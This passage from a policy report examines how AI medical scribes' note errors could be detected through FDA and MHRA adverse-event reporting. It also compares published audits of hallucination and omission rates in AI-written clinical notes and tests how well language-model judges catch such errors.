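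Four other cases come from a Guardian report of 31 August, not from that publication. Stanciuc summarises the report without naming the products or describing any physical injuries. The research also cannot show how common such errors are. It drew on an opinion poll, case studies from local organisations and a survey that 44 people chose to answer, of whom "a small number" reported errors, according to Healthwatch England's *Full Public Committee Papers* (2026). The cases are still useful for testing the definitions, on the assumption that each scribe was legally a device.

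When "null" was dropped from "null demyelination", the known harm was a false diagnosis and the distress it presumably caused. That would not normally be a serious injury under American law, so a US hospital would have no duty to report it. The manufacturer's duty would depend on how it described the fault. If the fault is "misreports a demyelination result", further tests would probably catch a repeat before treatment began. If it is "drops a word that reverses the meaning", a repeat could turn "do not restart the blood thinner" into an instruction to restart it. The broader description is more sensible, since nothing suggests that the fault is confined to one disease. In Britain the case is probably reportable on either description, because a misdiagnosis qualifies if it might lead to serious harm. Anyone who compared the note with the original result could have noticed the error.

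The similar drug name is the strongest candidate for a reportable event in both countries. There is no report that the patient took the wrong drug, and the prescription may have been correct. But a later doctor could prescribe from the note, and with some pairs of drugs the result could be fatal. A pharmacist might notice the discrepancy, or the patient might notice an unfamiliar medicine in a letter.

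**The missing instruction.** A consultant told a patient to get a migraine prescription renewed, but the summary did not mention this. A patient who runs out of migraine medicine may suffer badly, but usually without the permanent or life-threatening harm that makes an injury serious. The same omission could be dangerous if the medicine prevented epileptic seizures. However, the manufacturer could argue that leaving out one instruction is imperfect summarising rather than a malfunction. The error is also likely to stay hidden unless the patient remembers the instruction and checks the summary. This error is the least likely of the four to be reported.

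The invented instruction to continue Prozac is a clear failure to perform as intended, even though no harm is known. Another doctor might issue the prescription, or avoid a suitable treatment because it interacts with Prozac. The American rule requires that a repeat be "likely" to cause serious injury, which is debatable for Prozac but hardly for insulin. In Britain the possibility of harm would be enough. The patient or the doctor could discover the error by reading the note.

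Clinicians' signatures on these notes would not make any of the errors unreportable, but they could easily affect how people classify the errors. The person who called the July misdiagnosis a typo was treating it as a clerical slip, and a hospital that thinks a colleague made a slip has no reason to contact a device manufacturer.

A manufacturer can also learn of an incident from outside the health service. The MHRA accepts journal articles and social media as sources of reports, and a press report could presumably count too. But 27 scribes are in use in England, so if an account doesn't name the product, a vendor cannot tell whether the error was its own.

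### A missed allergy

Suppose that in March a woman tells a hospital doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The AI scribe, which is legally a medical device, leaves this out of the note. The doctor signs the note, and nobody adds the allergy to her record. In October another doctor at the same hospital finds no allergy listed and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Minutes after the first dose, she can hardly breathe. Emergency staff treat her with adrenaline, and she recovers.

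The omission of the allergy in March may already be a reportable malfunction, because a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury. But nobody knows about it, so no reporting deadline has started. If the doctor had noticed the omission and added the allergy, an American hospital would still not have had to report it to anyone. The manufacturer would have had to report it only if it had learned of the error.

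The prescription in October changes nothing, because the prescriber sees an empty allergy list and has no reason to doubt it, and any software that checks new prescriptions against the list will find no conflict.

The reaction is life-threatening, so it is a serious injury, but the hospital's 10 working days to report it begin only when its medical staff have information reasonably suggesting that a device may have contributed. At this stage, their information suggests that a drug did. If the woman says that she told a doctor about her allergy in March, the obvious explanation is that the doctor forgot to write it down. Someone has to open the March note, find out that a scribe drafted it, and connect the missing allergy to the reaction.

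The hospital may never get that far. Under Part 803, it must supply what it can learn through reasonable follow-up within its own facility, but need not investigate by obtaining information it does not reasonably know. If the March visit had taken place at an independent doctor's office, the hospital might not have the note, and the office would have no duty to report.

If a safety reviewer does make the connection 40 days after the reaction, the hospital has 10 working days, or about two weeks, to notify the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 30 days to notify the FDA, and must also investigate the cause. If both use all their time, the FDA hears about the case 12 weeks after the reaction and nearly ten months after the faulty note. Had the woman died, the hospital would have had to tell the FDA directly, also within 10 working days.

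In Britain the manufacturer would have 15 days from learning of the case to report it, or 10 if its risk analysis had not covered this kind of harm. A missed allergy is such an obvious hazard for a scribe that a competent manufacturer would have included it in the analysis, and so would have 15 days. The hospital could report the case to the MHRA, but the 2024 Regulations would not require it to.

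Somebody would probably file a report about amoxicillin, not the scribe. The reaction followed the dose within minutes, the drug's name is on the prescription, and doctors are used to treating allergic reactions as drug reactions. The scribe had left a sentence out of a note seven months earlier. Health professionals in the United States can use the same voluntary form for devices and other FDA-regulated products, so the paperwork is not the obstacle there. A report naming amoxicillin would be accurate, but it would add one more case to a well-known side effect of penicillins, and no one analysing it would have reason to look for a scribe.

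## What adverse-event reporting has caught from AI devices already covered by it

Companies that sell AI for reading scans, identifying bacteria or monitoring hearts have for years had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Their reporting record is the best available test of the third premise, that someone notices failures and reports them.

### What a MAUDE report contains

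A report in MAUDE, the FDA's database, combines coded fields with a written account. The fields record the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), its date and setting, the reporter's occupation, the product's name and a three-letter code for the kind of device. The written account describes what happened and often what the manufacturer found when it investigated. To study AI devices, researchers have to search MAUDE for product names or clearance numbers from a separate FDA list.

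Manufacturers file most adverse-event reports on AI devices. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021. Manufacturers filed 241, voluntary reporters 14, and hospitals and other user facilities 11. Some manufacturers' reports begin with a call from a patient or hospital, but a company can report only problems it hears about or finds itself.

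MAUDE has no denominator because people file reports only when something goes wrong. Nobody tells the FDA how many scans an AI tool read, or how many it read correctly.

The number of reports is not a reliable count of failures either. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. For some devices, the agency also lets manufacturers combine similar malfunctions in a single summary report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for this.

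MAUDE was still receiving updates after the date set for its replacement. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) appeared on 18 August. The new system publishes reports as they arrive, which will help people spot clusters sooner but will not provide the denominator needed to calculate event rates.

### 943 reports on 823 devices

The most detailed study of these reports is Babic, Cohen and colleagues' *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). They started with the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices in a final set of 823. Of these reports, 857 were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths.

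Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63 per cent. One is a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, and most of its 319 reports concern misidentified organisms. The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, with 275 reports, mainly about wrong readings. (The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent of the reports, but its table does not support that figure.) Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are worse than others. Their makers may have more customers or be more careful about reporting.

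None of the 943 reports included the setting of the event, and many lacked other basic facts. About a third had no event date and 30 per cent had no reporter's occupation, compared with 22 and 13 per cent respectively of reports on devices in general. Manufacturers could not always get the missing information afterwards. DarioHealth recorded that one customer refused to help it troubleshoot and that another never replied to repeated messages.

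Even a completed field can mislead. Both deaths were of people who used the Dario monitor, and in each case a relative told the company about the death without blaming the device. HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a scan, gave a negative result for a patient who later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the false result to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues regard "injury" as the wrong label because the software had not failed. But user error counts under US reporting rules, so HeartFlow had good reason to report it. Still, anyone who counts injuries without reading the accounts will mistake this one for a software fault.

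Some problems do not fit an adverse-event report, because the report describes one case and the fault can be found only by comparing several. Suppose a tool tells a patient that she has an 80 per cent chance of a disease, and she turns out not to have it. Her case alone does not show a malfunction, because the tool allowed for a 20 per cent chance that she was healthy. If the tool gives the same 80 per cent to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is plainly wrong, but no single case shows this. The same is true of a tool that works worse for one ethnic group, or that gives different answers for two nearly identical patients.

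Adverse-event reporting also misses devices that aren't useful. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that emergency doctors ignore it. The doctors would have no reason to report a malfunction, and the manufacturer would have nothing to pass on.

### How often the AI was at fault

Many reports on "AI devices" have little to do with AI. In the analysis of 266 reports, 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine, mostly because of mechanical failures such as an arm that moved unexpectedly. The researchers attributed 82 per cent of all 266 reports to the device failing to capture data or capturing bad data, and only 25 reports, about 9 per cent, to errors by the algorithm.

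Only 18 reports involved mistakes in using the device, but 10 of those described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device faults. Five of the 18 involved people having a heart attack whose home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could not detect heart attacks, and its instructions said so, but at least one person delayed seeking help because of the result. The sample is small, and people may be more likely to report a misuse when it hurts someone. Still, these reports suggest that surveillance of AI scribes would need to cover poor recordings and unread drafts as well as the language model.

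Many reports don't make clear whether the AI contributed to the event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classified 108 of 429 reports as potentially related to AI, but another 148, more than a third, contained too little information to decide. Reuters later counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on products from the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

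The make-up of the list explains part of this. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that 399 of the list's 1,614 entries were imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and scanners, where the AI may only reduce noise or help position the patient. Researchers also disagree about which devices to count. The analysis of 266 reports left out blood glucose meters because it found no evidence that the meters themselves used machine learning, while more than a quarter of the reports in Babic and colleagues' study are about a glucose monitor.

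### Recalls without reports

Recalls are a check on the reports because they show faults that a manufacturer considered worth correcting. A US recall can remove a product from the market, but for software it may be just an update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. The search found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Seventy-nine recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices as a whole. The study missed any faults that manufacturers fixed through software updates they hadn't labelled as recalls.

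Two other studies make it possible to compare recalls with adverse-event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered devices cleared up to July 2023, and Ren and colleagues extended the period to August 2024.

| Study | AI devices | With a MAUDE report | Recalled | Recalled without a MAUDE report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 36 | 40 | 26 |
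| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 52 | 43 | 29 |

In both studies, about two-thirds of the recalled devices had no report in MAUDE. The studies are not independent, because they draw on the same FDA list and cover many of the same products, but they used different methods to match devices to reports.

The table also contains evidence in favour of reporting. In Ren and colleagues' study, manufacturers recalled 27 per cent of the devices that had a MAUDE report and only 3 per cent of those that had none. Reports therefore indicate which products have problems, though not necessarily in time to warn of a recall, because the study counted reports made both before and after recalls. Even uninformative reports may matter, since manufacturers recalled nine of the 18 devices that had reports or safety notices coded as containing insufficient information.

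A recall without a report does not necessarily mean that reporting failed, because the manufacturer may have found the fault in its own tests before it affected anyone. Seven of the 29 devices appeared in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in Europe, so information about some faults existed outside MAUDE. The other 22 appeared in neither source, so a regulator watching only incoming reports and notices would have had no sign of trouble with them.

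### Safe devices or unseen failures

Of the 903 devices, 826 had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. One explanation is that these devices are safe. Most AI devices assist a clinician who can overrule them, and software on an ordinary computer can't burn a patient or trap a hand. Manufacturers had recalled 2 per cent of the stand-alone software products in Ren and colleagues' study, and 12 per cent of those that combined software with hardware.

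The other explanation is that failures occur but no one reports them. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises companies on device regulation, examined stand-alone AI software among roughly 1,500 authorised devices. It found no reports or recalls for ten product types, which cover 244 devices and include tools for detecting cancers and fractures. The figure of zero is slightly wrong, since Babic and colleagues' table contains two reports for one of the ten types, but two is still very few for 244 devices.

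Hardian Health argues that such a record cannot mean the tools never err, because even an algorithm that is 95 per cent accurate is wrong one time in twenty. If a tool misses 5 per cent of fractures and hospitals use it on 100,000 patients with fractures, it will miss 5,000. The database could still be empty for either of two reasons. Radiologists may catch nearly all of these fractures, in which case patients are safe even though the tool often fails, or they may miss some and never connect the late diagnosis with the software.

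Adverse events involving AI devices are probably under-reported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists three reasons that apply to medical devices generally: staff do not recognise that a device was involved, do not know how to report it, or work in places where people don't usually report. The FDA also doubts that users can be relied on to notice performance problems. In April 2026 it rejected a broad claim that users can detect them, along with other arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

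The number of reports also seems to depend on how hard a manufacturer looks for problems. HeartFlow regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives, and the maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy-planning software, reported minor problems more than 90 times without needing a recall. Both products rank among the most reported stand-alone AI tools, probably because their makers are diligent. If other companies searched as carefully, many devices that now have no reports would presumably have some.

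Settling the question would take an independent check on a known number of uses, because more reports could come from either more failures or better reporting. Suppose reviewers re-examine 3,000 scans that an AI tool has read and find 20 errors serious enough to report. If the hospital and the manufacturer had reported one of them, reporting caught 5 per cent of them. If the reviewers find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, and the lack of reports is reassuring. Researchers would also have to follow the patients, since an error that a radiologist corrects does no harm.

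In Kenya, reviewers examined 1,469 consultations at 16 primary-care clinics where a language model advised clinicians, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 per cent). Sixty-seven of these recommendations reached the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite the two studies to show why harmful output and harm to patients need separate measurement. They also suggest that both explanations for the missing reports can be partly true, since errors can be common but rarely cause serious injury within two weeks. A missed allergy, for example, may not cause harm until much later.

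The American studies don't show how well reporting would work for AI scribes, because they begin with the FDA's list of authorised AI devices, which generally leaves out plain scribes. They would therefore not have counted a doctor's voluntary report about one. In 2026 the FDA asked for input on how certain non-device software functions, which could include scribes, affect patient safety.

### Signals and rates

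Defenders of reporting can fairly object that much of this criticism holds it to the wrong standard, because its purpose is to raise signals of possible hazards for investigation. The FDA describes signals as patterns or clusters of events that might point to an unknown risk. Investigators don't need to know how often a device is used to recognise one. Two reports that a remote patient-monitoring system called WAVE had failed to send emergency alerts were enough to show that the fault existed and could kill, though no one was seriously hurt. Someone also reported that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, was mislabelling parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, told Reuters that the report did not indicate any safety issue.

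Reporting can work very well for physical devices. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* used software to sort 6,930 MAUDE reports on four catheter systems that treat irregular heart rhythms with electrical pulses. The reports were detailed enough to separate harms specific to this technique, such as spasm of the heart's arteries, from the usual complications of such procedures. These four systems drew seven times as many reports as the 823 AI devices. An artery spasm during a procedure is hard to overlook, and the team knows which device it was using, so the higher count does not show that the catheters are more dangerous.

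The FDA also works with over 300 clinical facilities through its MedSun programme to detect and understand problems (FDA, 2026). The facilities send reports to the agency, but their staff still have to notice a failure before they can report it.

A signal is much harder to interpret when a product changes. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, roughly nine times as many a year. In most of the reported injuries, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Surgeons may have used the system far more often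 after 2021, or lawsuits may have prompted more reports. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the reports can't show whether the AI made surgery more dangerous.

Adverse-event reporting could reveal a new and striking fault in an AI scribe, such as when it starts putting one patient's medicines in another patient's note. It is less likely to reveal a gradual decline, because each clinician sees the same kind of slip as before, only slightly more often, and has nothing new to report.

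## How often AI-written notes are wrong, and how the count is made

To find a decline that no individual clinician can see, someone has to measure a scribe's error rate and later measure it again in the same way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites reported rates of invented content from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Researchers tested different software on different tasks, but they also counted differently, and the counting method can change the rate severalfold for the same notes.

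### Types of error and units of counting

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of two commercial scribes into four classes. An omission leaves out key information, such as which ear the doctor examined. An addition inserts inappropriate content, including fabrications. A wrong output gets a fact wrong, for example by linking contrast dye to the wrong test. The fourth class is correct text that is irrelevant or misplaced.

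Some errors need a more specific description. Wrong attribution assigns a true fact to the wrong person. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a scribe recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. It also reports patient history recorded as examination findings. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that an examination was impossible, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. The description may be accurate, but a later reader would think a clinician had seen the rash.

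Researchers classify errors differently. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) count a sentence that reverses what someone said as a hallucination, while Biro's scheme would probably class it as a wrong output. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) separate hallucinations from "accidental inclusions", which are things someone did say but which the scribe misattributed or should have left out. The "hallucination rates" published in two studies can therefore cover different kinds of error.

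The unit used to count errors matters as much. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47 per cent. Those sentences came from 450 notes, so there were about 42 hallucinated sentences per 100 notes. The researchers measured omissions against transcript sentences, and found that the notes wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590. That is 3.45 per cent, or nearly four sentences per note.

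A third option is to give each class as a share of all errors. Biro and colleagues tested two scribes, and omissions made up 83 per cent of the first one's errors and 54 per cent of the second's. These shares help in deciding what to look for, but they cannot show whether a product is getting better. If the first scribe stopped making every kind of error except omissions, its omission share would rise to 100 per cent.

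### Three scribes, 142 consultations

Fox and colleagues gave the same 142 consultations to three unnamed commercial AI scribes. Fifty-seven were mock consultations between British clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. One product writes two versions of each note, and the three products produced 565 notes in total.

An AI model then searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 candidates, which the researchers estimate to be about 265 distinct errors, because several searches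 could find the same error.

At least one upheld error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One scribe recorded half the actual dose of paracetamol. Another listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, in place of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

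Error rates for individual products ranged from 21.3 to 42.3 per cent, but these figures are not a fair comparison because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts, while the other two worked from recordings. The rate also depended on the consultations, ranging from 13.5 per cent of notes for one group of consultations that the researchers had written to 43.4 per cent for the British mock consultations. A hospital's error rate could therefore change just because it started using its scribe in a new kind of clinic.

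None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which probably raised the count. When a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes often invented the missing detail, and one patient was recorded as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Without the invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8 per cent. That figure would apply to a scribe connected to hospital records only if the record prevented all of these errors and caused no new ones.

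Two clinicians checked samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But they also judged every rejected candidate in their samples to be a real error, nine for the co-author and four for the independent clinician. Together they turned down only one of 46 items. The samples are too small and one-sided to show whether the panel was right about nearly everything it upheld and far too strict about the rest, or whether clinicians tend to accept an error once someone has pointed to it.

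### The same notes under four standards

Fox and colleagues then tested their own method. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and repeated the review using one of the same models and the same evidence. This time they gave the model a more lenient instruction, to uphold any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor. They had also saved each model's verdicts from the original review, so they could compare four standards.

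| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The model changed its verdict on 902 candidates under the lenient instruction, in every case from rejected to upheld. The 28 per cent rate covers only errors upheld after a hostile review, while the 97 per cent rate covers anything worth correcting, so neither is the true failure rate.

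The difference between the two models under the strict instruction may be more troubling for surveillance, because nobody would choose it. If a hospital reviewed its notes with Claude Opus 5 in spring and GPT-5.5 in autumn, using that same instruction, its measured failure rate would rise from 28 to 55 per cent even if the notes were no worse.

The standard affects some classes of error more than others. The strict panel upheld 32 per cent of candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 25 per cent of fabrications, which a reviewer can check against the text. It upheld only 6 per cent of omissions, because a reviewer can usually argue that the note did not need the missing fact. When GPT-5.5, itself a member of the panel, re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, it classified ten as rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though a doctor who looked only in the medication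 list would still have missed it. The share upheld changed most for text under the wrong heading, from 4 per cent under the strict instruction to 88.5 per cent under the lenient one.

These results come from a single run of the review, so nobody knows how much the figures would change if the researchers repeated it. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But they received no external funding, did not test their own product, and published their instructions and code. Two vendors' studies that they cite support the main point. In one, researchers cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2 to 9.1 per cent by accepting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent of AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2 per cent of the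 same notes.

### Why the audits do not form a league table

Four other audits, three of them already introduced, show how much the methods vary. The fourth is *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025).

| Audit | Notes assessed | Who judged them | Main result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, by two commercial scribes | Trainee doctors who had read the scripts aloud; two researchers classified the errors | An error in 70% of notes | A hospital group's research institute |
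| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | The physicians who had seen the patients | An omission in 18% of notes, a hallucination in 11.5% | A university health system testing a scribe |
| Palm and colleagues | 97 by a commercial scribe and 97 by specialists | Two clinicians per note, who did not know its origin | Hallucinations in 31% of AI notes | Suki, the scribe's vendor |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, nearly all by GPT-4 under varying instructions | Two doctors per note, and a senior clinician where they disagreed | Hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences | Tortus, another vendor |

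The vendor Tortus has the lowest percentage here, but it is a percentage of sentences, while the others are percentages of whole notes. It is also an average that Asgari and colleagues took across 18 experiments, so it doesn't describe any product. In those experiments, they changed their instructions to the model to try to improve the results, and sometimes made them worse. Across 25 notes, one version produced one major hallucination and another produced 25.

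The audits also differed in what reviewers compared the notes with. Biro's trainees had just read the conversation aloud. Taylor's physicians relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and counted an omission if they would have included the information themselves. Taylor's physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. However, theirs is the only audit of the four in which physicians assessed notes of their own patients' visits.

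Reviewers who check a note against an audio recording cannot count omissions of details that nobody said aloud. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could see as well as hear simulated medication histories omitted 10 of 2,160 pieces of information. Fox and colleagues point out that adding vision removed almost all the omissions that occurred with sound alone. A note from a scribe that only listens is missing those details when compared with what happened in the room, but may be complete when compared with the transcript.

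Using the same unit does not solve the problem either. Taylor found an omission in 18 per cent of notes, and Fox's strict panel found one in 15.4 per cent, but Taylor's figure comes from physicians remembering real visits and Fox's from AI models told to reject whatever they could. The figures could be close by coincidence, and Fox and colleagues call the result consistent rather than a validation.

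Overall quality ratings avoid the need to count errors, but they can be high even when notes contain errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reported good or excellent ratings for the medical notes from all six products, although all six had omitted or deleted words. A product could start omitting allergies from its notes and still score well for organisation and readability.

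### Notes written by clinicians

Clinicians also forget things and make mistakes in their notes. A regulator can detect a decline in an AI scribe by comparing it with its earlier results. To decide whether the scribe is too dangerous to use, the regulator needs to know what would replace it.

Palm and colleagues asked specialists to write notes from the same recordings as the AI scribe. Reviewers found hallucinations in 20 per cent of the specialists' notes, compared with 31 per cent of the scribe's. They rated the specialists' notes as more accurate and more concise, and the scribe's as more thorough and better organised. They still preferred the scribe's note in 47 per cent of comparisons and the specialist's in 39 per cent. Asgari and colleagues found that clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

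A study led by Ashok Reddy is less favourable to AI scribes. It compared 11 of them with 18 human note-takers on five standard primary-care cases, using 30 raters, according to HealthDay (2026). The AI scribes scored lower on every aspect of quality, and in a case of back pain they averaged 20.3 points out of 50 against 43.8 for humans, The Hospitalist reported. They did especially badly on thoroughness and organisation, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Those were the two qualities on which Palm's reviewers preferred the AI. The recordings may explain part of the difference. According to NEJM Clinician, two of Reddy's cases included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to transcribe.

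In both studies, the people who wrote the human notes worked from a recording and were not looking after the patient. A busy doctor probably writes a worse note. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* used a more realistic comparison, the notes clinicians had produced for the same outpatient appointments. The AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, although the clinicians' notes were slightly better on accuracy. Only 18 pairs of notes were compared, which is weak evidence that AI scribes are better, but the result shows how much the choice of human baseline could matter.

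Error rates for clinician-written notes also depend on how errors are counted. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. The AI found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and an average of 10.7 per note in the British collection. Asgari and colleagues report that an earlier study of the same British consultations found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. The 100 per cent failure rate for clinicians is not comparable with the 31.3 per cent for scribes, because the researchers used a different and much stricter method for the clinicians' notes.

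Even a fair comparison of notes would not measure what happens to patients. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that the safety of scribes is still an open question, and that answering it requires comparing clinical outcomes between scribes and other ways of taking notes.

### Can software do the checking?

Doctors cannot reread thousands of notes a month, so vendors and hospitals increasingly use a language model as a judge to check notes against transcripts and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges detect omissions. They corrected notes against the transcripts, then paired each with a copy containing a single error. They removed a fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202.

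Eight versions of a judge scored both notes in each pair. A judge that guessed would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. The judges did so 79 to 94 per cent of the time for added or altered facts, counting ties as half, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time for omissions. Omissions are probably harder to detect because they leave no text in the note for the judge to check.

The results were worse when the judge was given only one note, as it would be in practice, without a perfect copy to compare it with. The most accurate version in the paired test flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of notes without one. Suppose 10 per cent of a hospital's notes have a serious omission, and an update doubles this to 20 per cent. At those rates, the share of notes the judge flags would rise from 6.7 to 6.9 per cent, which is too small a change to notice.

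Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times did not make it useful for detecting omissions. Detection improved when the researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9 per cent of notes with omissions and 6.2 per cent of those without. In the same hospital, the share of notes it flagged would rise from 9.3 to 12.3 per cent, a change large enough to detect with enough notes. But the method still missed most omissions, and the cut-offs that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from real scribes.

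These figures depend partly on the model. A judge model from another company, given one of the same sets of instructions, flagged about 20 per cent of notes with omissions and at most 3.6 per cent of those without. This was a much better result, but the model was still far better at finding added and altered facts than omissions.

It is less clear that people share this weakness. Biro and colleagues expect clinicians to find omissions harder to spot than other errors because they have to rely on memory. But in a separate experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. This is weak evidence, since a message is much shorter than a consultation note, but it suggests that human review would give a fairer picture of omissions than an ordinary AI judge, even though people miss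 most errors of both kinds.

### What a regulator would have to fix

NHS England tells organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues observe that there is no standard for producing one. They cite a vendor that advertised a 90.2 per cent success rate in capturing information. The vendor had counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical, and a buyer could not tell this from the figure.

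To compare such error rates, or follow one over time, a regulator would first need a written rubric for what counts as an error. The rubric would have to say whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing, whether a scribe may make reasonable inferences, and how sure a reviewer must be to record an error. It would also have to list the kinds of error to search for, because any kind that reviewers don't look for will appear to have a rate of zero.

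The measure could be the share of notes with at least one serious error, which is easy to understand. But the share stays the same if notes that already contain one serious error begin to contain three, so a regulator would also want the number of serious errors per 100 notes.

A count of serious errors also needs a definition of "serious". Taylor and colleagues let each physician rate the possible harm from 0 to 5. Physicians gave a 3 to a false statement that a patient took methadone, a 4 to a false diagnosis of diabetes, and a 5 to a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of metformin. Each rating may have made sense for that patient, but another doctor could easily have ranked the errors differently. AI models can also disagree about importance. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without a rubric, the models' agreement was barely better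 than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With a written rubric, kappa reached 0.66, although the two tests used different facts and different pairs of models.

The choice of reviewer is the hardest to standardise. An AI judge applies the same rules to every note, but its supplier may change it. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. A regulator could require vendors to name the reviewer, publish its instructions and test it on notes with known errors, including omissions. Whenever the reviewer changed, the old and new reviewers would then need to assess the same notes for a period.

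Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that the passing mark should depend on the clinical risks of each application, not on a universal cut-off. This is reasonable, because an omission rate that is tolerable in a dermatology clinic could be unacceptable where doctors prescribe chemotherapy. But a regulator can let the acceptable rate vary while requiring everyone to measure it in the same way.

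The method can detect change without finding every error. If it reliably finds half of them, the count will still double when the true number doubles. But it must find a reasonable share of each important class of error. A hospital that relied on Fox's strict panel would have a good chance of noticing an increase in wrong doses, but could miss a similar increase in omitted allergies.

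## Silent performance drift and how it can be detected

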